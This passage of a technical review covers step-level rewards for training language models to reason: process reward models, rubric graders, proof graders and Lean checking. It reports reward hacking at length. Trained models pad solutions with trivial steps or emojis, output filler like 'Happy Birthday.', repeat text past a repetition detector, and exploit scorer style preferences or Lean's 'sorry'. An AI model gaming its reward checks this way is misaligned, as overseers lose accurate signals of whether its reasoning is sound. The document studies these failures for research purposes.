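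$$n\ge\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

results. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a small ε, this is about 1,900 results for a step 50 steps before the end and about 380,000 for one 100 steps before it. A million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps back, but only 32 if η is 0.7.

Continuation sampling faces the same difficulty when an early step has only a small effect. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it takes about 5,000 continuations from before the step and as many from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Emadi suggests that VinePPO works because it reduces the effective depth, but VinePPO's continuations still run to the final answer. Yue, Dong and colleagues shorten the distance to the answer by making the model answer immediately.

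Emadi also argues that sampling more responses in parallel helps little, because their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, even 500 responses would give only about as much information as five independent ones. This could limit what a learner finds out about a general kind of step from responses that all contain the same earlier mistakes. It does not limit measurement of the success rate at one particular point, because separately sampled continuations are independent once the text before them is fixed.

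The papers differ mainly in their assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that *C* stays manageable and that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. Emadi says their result does not apply to reasoning because *C* grows exponentially with length. The goals also differ, since Jia and colleagues want a policy that earns a high reward, while Emadi wants to know whether a given step was valid. If later steps usually repair an early error, a model can earn nearly the full reward without learning that the step was wrong.

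### Judges that learn to check steps

Rewards for final verdicts can still teach a model to check steps if its task is to judge solutions. Fan and colleagues gave a model a problem and a finished solution. The model reasoned about the solution, labelled each step as valid or invalid, and then predicted whether the final answer was right. The reward depended only on this prediction, but the step labels got the same advantage as the prediction, as is usual in GRPO.

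After training on 3,200 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, up from 60.3. That was higher than the untrained judges GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3) and a little below o1-mini (87.9). The non-thinking version's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7.

Writing out the reasoning before giving labels was essential for the non-thinking version. One pass through the training data raised its score by 13.9 points with reasoning but only 0.7 points without it. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes another method that learns from final answers, in which a model predicts the chance of success after each step and labels steps by the change in its prediction. The method scored 28.6 when trained on the same 3,200 solutions and 45.3 when trained on 197,000.

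Fan and colleagues explain the result with a lower bound on how much information the judge's reasoning *Z* contains about the validity *Y* of the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

*D* is whether the answer is right and *R* is what the model has picked up before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, the second depends on the judge's error rate *P<sub>e</sub>*, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were valid.

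Flawed solutions that reach the right answer increase the third term. Suppose half the solutions are sound and always reach the right answer, the judge's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and *R* contains no useful information. If flawed solutions always end in a wrong answer, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If 30% of them end in the right answer, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.02 bits.

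Such solutions can also train the judge to overlook errors. A judge that detects the false claim that 15 is prime, and therefore predicts that the answer 77 is wrong, gets no reward, while one that misses the error and predicts that the answer is right gets the full reward.

A judge can also get better at predicting whether answers are right without getting better at checking steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's predictions quickly became more accurate, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Gains were smaller on tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. On those tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. A failure in these tasks may come from an action the agent never took, so no visible step is clearly wrong.

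Better step checking also improved the choice among finished solutions only slightly. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked one of eight responses to each problem, the chosen answer was right 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

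## Adding scores for individual steps, and how models exploit them

Sampled continuations measure how much a step helps, not whether it is valid. To reward validity, developers can train a second model, called a process reward model or step scorer, to read a solution and judge each step. A good one would give "15 is prime" a low score even though the total still comes out at 77.

### What a step scorer learns from

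Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a step scorer by replacing the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one that outputs a score. They trained it on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the steps of solutions as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* estimates that about 20% of these human labels are wrong.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used automatic labels instead. A model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, and a lenient rule counted the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. If each continuation from a flawed step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of the eight will do so 57% of the time, so the scorer is trained to treat the step as correct more often than not.

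Step scorers can help choose among finished solutions. Given 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, Cheng and colleagues' scorer picked a correct one for 62.6% of the problems, while the most common answer was correct for 57.4%. During training, however, the model can adapt its responses to the scorer.

Developers combine the scores with the answer check in several ways:

| Method | How the scores affect training |
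|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The response earns the outcome reward plus a multiple of its step scores |
| Penalty | Badly scored steps lower the reward, but well-scored steps add nothing |
| Gate | The scores count only when the answer check gives a certain result |
| Filter | The scores help decide which responses to train on, but the reward depends only on the answer |

Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks, makes the reward for reasoning depend on how the program runs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists it among designs that combine rewards for reasoning with rewards for correct answers.

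### Why adding up the scores fails

Adding up step scores rewards length, just as adding up success rates does. Ten steps scored 0.9 each add up to more than three perfect steps, so the model can raise its reward by padding its solutions with easy steps.

Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A right answer was worth 5 points, and each step was worth up to 1. With the answer reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and kept falling. The model had learned to write many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one such response scored 146 points.

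Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but adding easy steps can still raise a low average. An average also hides single errors. If seven steps score 0.95 each and the false claim that 15 is prime scores 0.10, the average is still 0.84.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. Clip turns the scores into penalties by replacing each score *s<sub>k</sub>* with

$$\min(s_k-\eta,\;0)$$

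where η is a threshold. With η at 0.95, ten steps at 0.9 earn −0.5 and three perfect steps earn 0, so padding no longer pays. Delta instead gives each step its own score minus the score of the next one, and gives the last step nothing. If the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, they earn 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. PPO credits a step with all the rewards still to come, so each step before the last ends up with its own score plus the reward for the answer.

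With both fixes, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with training on answers alone. The team measured only accuracy, so the experiment shows that the fixes stopped the damage but not that they improved the reasoning.

### Crediting only the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, scores a response by its lowest step score. The ten steps at 0.9 earn 0.9 in total, and the three perfect steps earn 1.0. Adding a step can never raise the minimum. In the ideal version of the rule, every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the minimum, and later steps receive nothing. The software approximates this by giving low scores much more weight than high ones.

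The team trained three models on about 8,000 problems. In the combined runs, the answer check applied to only a tenth of the problems, and the step scorer to all of them. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Answer check only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
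| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Runs with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps as runs with the answer check to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Training collapsed at step 25 when the step scores were added up instead of taking their minimum.

The combined method's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, the average lead is 0.6 points. The two other models gained more evenly, by about 3.4 points on the same four benchmarks. The table uses the best version saved during each run, so it doesn't show any later collapse. These scores measure correct answers, not whether the steps became more valid.

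Several exploits survived or appeared along the way:

- With summed scores, the model wrote about how it would approach the problem and never solved it. Planning steps scored well, while attempts at a solution risked a low score.
- With a baseline calculated per step, responses with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to put everything into one enormous step.
- With step scores alone, even the minimum rule failed at around step 270. The model wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right and cannot tell that no solution will follow, so it found no bad step.

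Including the answer check on a tenth of the problems prevented the last of these. But when the team doubled the weight of the step scores, a combined run with Qwen2.5-7B collapsed within five updates. Some long, highly repetitive responses had passed the answer check, and the model learned to repeat itself. Withholding the reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector did not help much, because the model found forms of repetition that the detector missed.

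### High scores for wrong answers

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one with an answer check as the only reward and one with a step scorer as the only reward. They multiplied the step scores to get the reward for a response. The copy trained with the answer check reached 71.11% on GSM8K, and the copy trained with the step scorer reached 31.16%.

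Adding steps cannot raise a product of step scores between 0 and 1, yet high-scoring wrong responses tended to be longer and have more steps than low-scoring ones. They also overused certain stylistic words. The exploit therefore depended on the kinds of text the scorer rated highly, as well as on how the software combined the scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two rewards produced nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K (92.33% and 92.00%). The team trained only a small set of parameters added to that model, which may have limited how far it could shift towards text the scorer rated highly.

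Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined these preferences more directly by inserting unsupported assumptions into solutions and comparing the scores before and after. The average score fell by 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step, but by only 0.15 for a Skywork scorer, which estimates the chance of success.

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only step scores as the reward. With a smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, as every response had become the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen scorer had earlier resisted an attack that searched for token strings to raise its scores, but this did not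 make it safe to use as a training reward.

To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team reworded the trained model's responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. In a separate test on a larger Skywork scorer, rewording ordinary solutions had changed scores by only 0.02 on average.

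The 57% that remained after rewording isn't necessarily better reasoning, because a solution can contain more elaborate mathematics and still be wrong. The problems were also far too hard for this model, so its low accuracy is weaker evidence of harm than the GSM8K comparison.

### Why scorers go out of date

A step scorer usually learns from a fixed collection of solutions, but the model it scores keeps changing during training. Suppose a scorer misjudges one kind of step that makes up 0.1% of its test data and gets everything else right, for a measured accuracy of 99.9%. If training makes that kind of step half of all the steps the model writes, the scorer's accuracy falls to 50%.

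Training tends to cause such shifts because it favours whatever the scorer overrates. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a scorer left unchanged loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen scorer's ratings matched answer correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct responses received low scores.

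Retraining the scorer along with the model requires fresh labels. People would have to repeatedly mark the steps of new responses. Labels can be generated automatically from continuations, but these measure only whether a step helps. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Correctness* that methods which update both models together lack accurate step scores. They looked instead for a way to use an imperfect, fixed scorer.

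### Filtering responses before training

PROF, a method from Ye and colleagues, samples more responses than it needs and uses the step scores to choose which ones to train on. In one setting, the model writes 16 responses and trains on eight. PROF separates responses with right answers from those with wrong ones and keeps as close to four of each as it can. Among the right ones, it keeps those with the highest average step score, after penalizing responses that have only one step or very many. Among the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains the model on the selected responses with the ordinary outcome reward.

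The team compared this with GRPO and with a weighted sum that added the average step score to the outcome reward. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Weighted sum | PROF, scores used for right answers | PROF, scores used for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

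Training with the weighted sum did worse than GRPO on all three models, and the models' responses grew long and repetitive. PROF did better than GRPO, although using the scores for wrong answers hurt the Llama model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PROF still outperformed GRPO when both received the same amount of computation, and it kept most of its gain with a weaker scorer.

Ye and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the reasoning behind right answers, and it found flaws in 8% of those from the GRPO model and 6% of those from the PROF model. In another test, they sampled continuations from each step of solutions that had reached the right answer, and the continuations succeeded more often for PROF. That test measures whether steps help reach the right answer, so Claude's check is better evidence of whether the reasoning is sound, but the difference it found is small and depends on an automatic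 judge.

The filter is only moderately selective. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of right answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of these flawed answers, while discarding half at random would remove 50%. About 18% of the remaining right answers were still flawed, and each would earn the full reward.

PROF's rule for balancing right and wrong answers also lets flawed reasoning through. If only two of 16 responses are right, PROF keeps both, whatever their scores. Lucky answers to hard problems therefore go unfiltered, and flawed reasoning produces the largest share of right answers on those problems.

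### Scoring steps only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the step scorer only when every answer in the group is wrong, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems, and one pass of GRPO reduced that share only to 39.9%.

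For step *j* of response *i*, with *S<sub>i</sub>* steps in total, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step onwards and compares the sum with those of all other steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}s_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every *c* in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A habit that inflates every *c* equally therefore gives the model no benefit.

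The proof does not cover padding. Suppose a group contains two wrong responses, one with three steps and the other with ten, and every step scores 0.9. The mean of *c* is about 4.2. All three steps of the short response are below this mean, but the first six steps of the long one are above it, so training favors the longer response. The gate limits this effect because the answer check replaces the step scores as soon as one response in the group is right.

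VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative changes. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Without the gate, the same step rewards lowered the average to 21.7%.

A separate experiment shows why a scorer can help on such problems despite its errors. The team selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every response still failed after one pass of GRPO, and trained a fresh copy of the model on those alone. The answer check gave almost no signal on these problems, and the model trained with it reached 49.4% on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% with the scorer as the only reward and 68.0% with VeriGate.

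The evidence on reasoning quality is limited. Agrawal and colleagues used a different step scorer to rate the responses, and it rated VeriGate's higher than those of the model trained only on step scores. This suggests less exploitation of the original scorer, but the test did not include the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar gate. During the first three passes through the data, a judge evaluates the steps in groups where every response is wrong. Some of these responses reason correctly but hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so the judge can credit useful reasoning that the answer check would miss. The gains varied by benchmark. When wrong responses were short or went wrong early, the judge's errors could make the method perform worse than GRPO.

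### Whether training needs step scorers

The strongest objection to scoring individual steps is that large-scale training has worked without it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made large gains with rewards only for answers and format, and DeepSeek's researchers listed step scorers among their unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also reports trying step rewards and abandoning them. The experiments tested several ways of dividing a response into steps and several sources of scores, including a judge model and rules that matched intermediate values. None helped at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. The only plausible signals were specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra.

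These results show that high accuracy does not require step scorers. They are weaker evidence about sound reasoning, which accuracy does not measure, but the audit by Ye and colleagues partly supports the objection for reasoning too. Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 26% of correct answers before training and 8% after ordinary GRPO. The answer reward may therefore account for most of the improvement, and PROF for only the last two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the figure before training comes from a separate sample.

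Rewarding correct steps does not guarantee valid reasoning, even when the steps are checked accurately. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, using software instead of a learned scorer to compare the model's intermediate calculations with those in a reference solution. Rewarding only matching calculations gave 63.7% accuracy, against 53.8% for rewarding only the answer. On 45 test questions, however, only 22% of the step-trained model's chains of thought were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid. That model had learned to produce correct calculations inside long, often contradictory solutions. A reward weighted 90% to steps and 10% to the answer gave 61.1% accuracy, with 60% of the chains valid.

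## Rewarding the soundness of the whole solution

Correct steps do not always make a valid argument, as the contradictory solutions in Palandye, Glick and Kaul's experiment showed. Some developers therefore reward the soundness of the whole solution, which requires a judge that the model cannot easily fool.

### Rubrics written for each problem

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem, covering the strategy, the calculations, the links between steps and the conclusion. The researchers designed Gemini's instructions to counter the six kinds of flaw they had identified. For example, a rubric requires explicit links between steps to discourage jumps to the answer. The rubrics also have to allow any valid method. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer differed from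 the reference answer.

Gemini then scored a set of solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its scores. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model scored each response using the problem and the rubric, and that score was the reward.

After training with an outcome reward, the model produced at least one correct response with reasoning judged sound in 1,024 attempts on 26.7% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 62.6% after training with rubrics. Pass@1024, which requires only a correct answer, was also higher with rubrics, at 84% instead of 58%. Jumps to the answer fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer solutions leaving more room for small mistakes.

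Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the judge in this evaluation and used a list of the same six flaws. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of error, the reward does not discourage that error, which also won't show up in the evaluation results.

Human annotators independently checked right answers from both models and found no sign that Gemini favored the rubric-trained one. Gemini passed 1 of that model's 153 flawed solutions and 8 of the other model's 152. But the annotators' verdicts show a much smaller improvement than the headline figures. They found flaws in 38% of the outcome-trained model's right answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of flawed ones hardly changed. Rubric training therefore seems to have helped the model solve more problems properly, without making right answers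 with flawed reasoning much rarer.

The headline figures are also easier to inflate, because one mistaken pass in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. Gemini passed about 3% of flawed solutions. If its errors were independent, a problem with 50 flawed solutions that reached the right answer, and no sound ones, would still count as solved 78% of the time. The counts of each flaw exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, so they would also have fallen if the model had learned to earn full marks with unsound solutions. Full marks from the smaller model did not guarantee soundness either, since 17.6% of the solutions it scored at 10 were flawed.

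### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Yu and colleagues added one of their two metrics to the outcome reward: either CIR, for how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, or SR, for whether another model can follow that reasoning without seeing the question. The combined reward for a response is

$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

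To save computation, the team calculated CIR at ten points in the chain of thought instead of after every token. With α or β set to 1, the rewarded metric rose, and the other generally rose too. Final accuracy was close to that from training with the outcome reward alone, although in further runs with the CIR reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first. On tasks the model could hardly solve at the start, the extra rewards did not reliably raise accuracy.

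A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning. The team tested for this by deleting paraphrases of the question and measuring SR again, and the gains remained.

Like the metrics, these rewards do not test whether the reasoning is valid. The paper includes a response to a MATH problem as an example of the longer, clearer reasoning that developed under an ordinary outcome reward. The problem is to find the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), with an area of 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The triangle's area is also 4.5, so this solution, like the flawed list of primes, could score well on both metrics.

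### A few good solutions before training

Yu and colleagues got larger gains by showing the model good solutions first. They chose eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero, including small sudokus and rotating tables of numbers. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote solutions as if teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, and then trained with the usual outcome reward. The approximate scores at the end were:

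| Example solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of them.

The examples probably helped by showing the model reasoning it would otherwise rarely try, which the outcome reward could then reinforce. The result also fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that flawed reasoning was less common after training on human-written solutions. However, Yu and colleagues did not check whether their model's steps were correct.

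### Grading complete proofs

Rewarding soundness also allows training on problems that ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any flaws, and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematical experts scored the first proofs, and the grader received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

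This reward had the same weakness as rewarding final answers, because the grader could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing errors. The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the result. The second grader's average quality rating of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

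The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. If *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ the model's own score and *m* the quality of its self-assessment, then a correctly formatted response earns

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, and nothing if it gives the proof full marks. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1.

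As the model improved, its errors became harder to find. The team collected many independent analyses of each new proof and had the second grader check every reported error. Confirmed errors lowered the proof's score, and a proof with none got full marks. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores entirely replaced human labels.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the training grader. The model reached these scores through extensive search, writing at least 64 proofs per problem and analyzing each one 64 times. The team did not train the same model with an outcome reward for comparison.

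Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, combined proof grading with rubrics and example solutions. Their 4-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones. It then trained with GRPO on scores from 0 to 7, which a small grader assigned using a marking scheme for each problem. The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem.

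A judge trained on labels that come from final answers is still rewarded for recognizing correct answers rather than sound reasoning. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first trains a model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference, so a judge that approved the solution counting 15 as a prime would have earned the full reward. The model is then trained with ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 3.7 points higher than with RLVR alone, and its responses were 42% shorter.

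### Errors that proof graders share

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek's reward for proofs, but without the part for self-assessment. The resulting model, the original model and a version trained to imitate another model's proofs together scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system's own graders and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both put the total at about 32. The whole difference came from two problems for which the official graders gave one point each. The team calls this a shared blind spot, which more graders of the same kind might not remove.

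The team also tested several rules for accepting proofs on 300 difficult examples, taking the jury's verdict as correct:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 judgments by the original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| All 16 judgments by the two further-trained models | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of those 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of those 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

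The system used the strictest rule because accepting an invalid proof ended the search, while rejecting a valid one only prolonged it. Even so, one of the 25 accepted proofs was invalid. It relied on a symmetry that did not hold, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions of the model had given it full marks every time they judged it.

The best rule for a search may not be the best one for training. If the errors were random, the strength of the training signal would be *J*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. *J* is 0.18 for the strictest rule and 0.46 for the original model, so a model would learn faster from the original, more lenient grader. But the model being trained can learn to write the kinds of invalid proof that a lenient grader accepts, and in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, wrong acceptances did far more harm than wrong rejections.

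### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker such as Lean avoids errors of judgment by testing every step of a proof written in a formal language. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Lean on logic problems in which a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. Before training, AI tools translated the premises and the statement into Lean. The model then wrote three arguments, one for each possible verdict, and added a formal proof wherever it claimed that the statement or its negation followed from the premises.

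The whole response earned a reward for the right verdict and format. Each line of argument also earned rewards for reaching the right conclusion, for being consistent with the final verdict and, if it needed one, for having a proof that Lean accepted. These extra rewards affected only that argument's tokens, so a valid argument could earn credit even if the response's verdict was wrong.

The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic problems shows what each part added:

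| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.70% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.00% |
| Translated problems, random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translated problems, rewards for verdict and format | 92.70% |
| The same, plus rewards for each argument | 93.67% |
| The same, plus up to three repairs using Lean's error messages | 96.53% |

Translation helped most. Rewards for the right verdict beat random ones by only 0.76 points, and the separate rewards for each argument, including those for valid proofs, added 0.97 points. The team measured accuracy but not how often the written reasoning was sound. It also kept only problems whose translation Lean could process and, for true and false statements, only those with an accepted proof. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems that are hard to formalize.

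Lean checks that the formal statement follows from the formal premises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check whether these mean the same as the original problem. If a translation turned "some" into "all", Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. If the translated premises contradicted one another, it could accept a proof of any statement. Lean also doesn't check the reasoning in ordinary language, so a model could write an invalid argument beside a valid proof. Two failed proof attempts don't show that a statement is unknown, because the model may have missed a proof.

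Formal languages can have loopholes too. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. *PhysProver* (2026) describes training on physics theorems, with no reward for proofs that contain this or similar keywords, to prevent reward hacking.

### Comparing the approaches

| | What it verifies | Main cost | Where it applies | How a model could pass without sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
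| Rubrics | Whether the solution meets criteria for that problem | A strong model to write rubrics and score examples, and a smaller one to read every response | Problems that the strong model can solve | Meet the criteria but make an error that the rubric does not cover |
| CIR and SR rewards | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning, or whether a reader can follow it | Extra answer predictions, or two calls to another model, for each response | Tasks with answers that a program can check | Write clear steps whose errors cancel |
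| Proof grading | Whether a trained grader finds errors in the argument | Expert labels at first, then a large grader for every proof | Problems that require a proof, even without a final answer | Make errors that the grader consistently misses |
| Formal checking | Whether a formal conclusion follows from formal premises | Translation and formal proof writing | Problems that can be translated faithfully | Prove a mistranslated statement, or put invalid prose beside a valid proof |

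Grading can take a small share of the computing power used in training. Moshkov and colleagues used 64 of their 1,088 processors, about 6%, to judge proofs.

The grading methods also differ in how they handle changes in the model during training. Shao, Luo and colleagues repeatedly retrained their grader on the model's newest proofs. Mang and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, and they warn that it may undervalue kinds of valid reasoning that were not in its training data. Lean's rules do not need updating as the model changes, but each new problem still needs a faithful translation into Lean.
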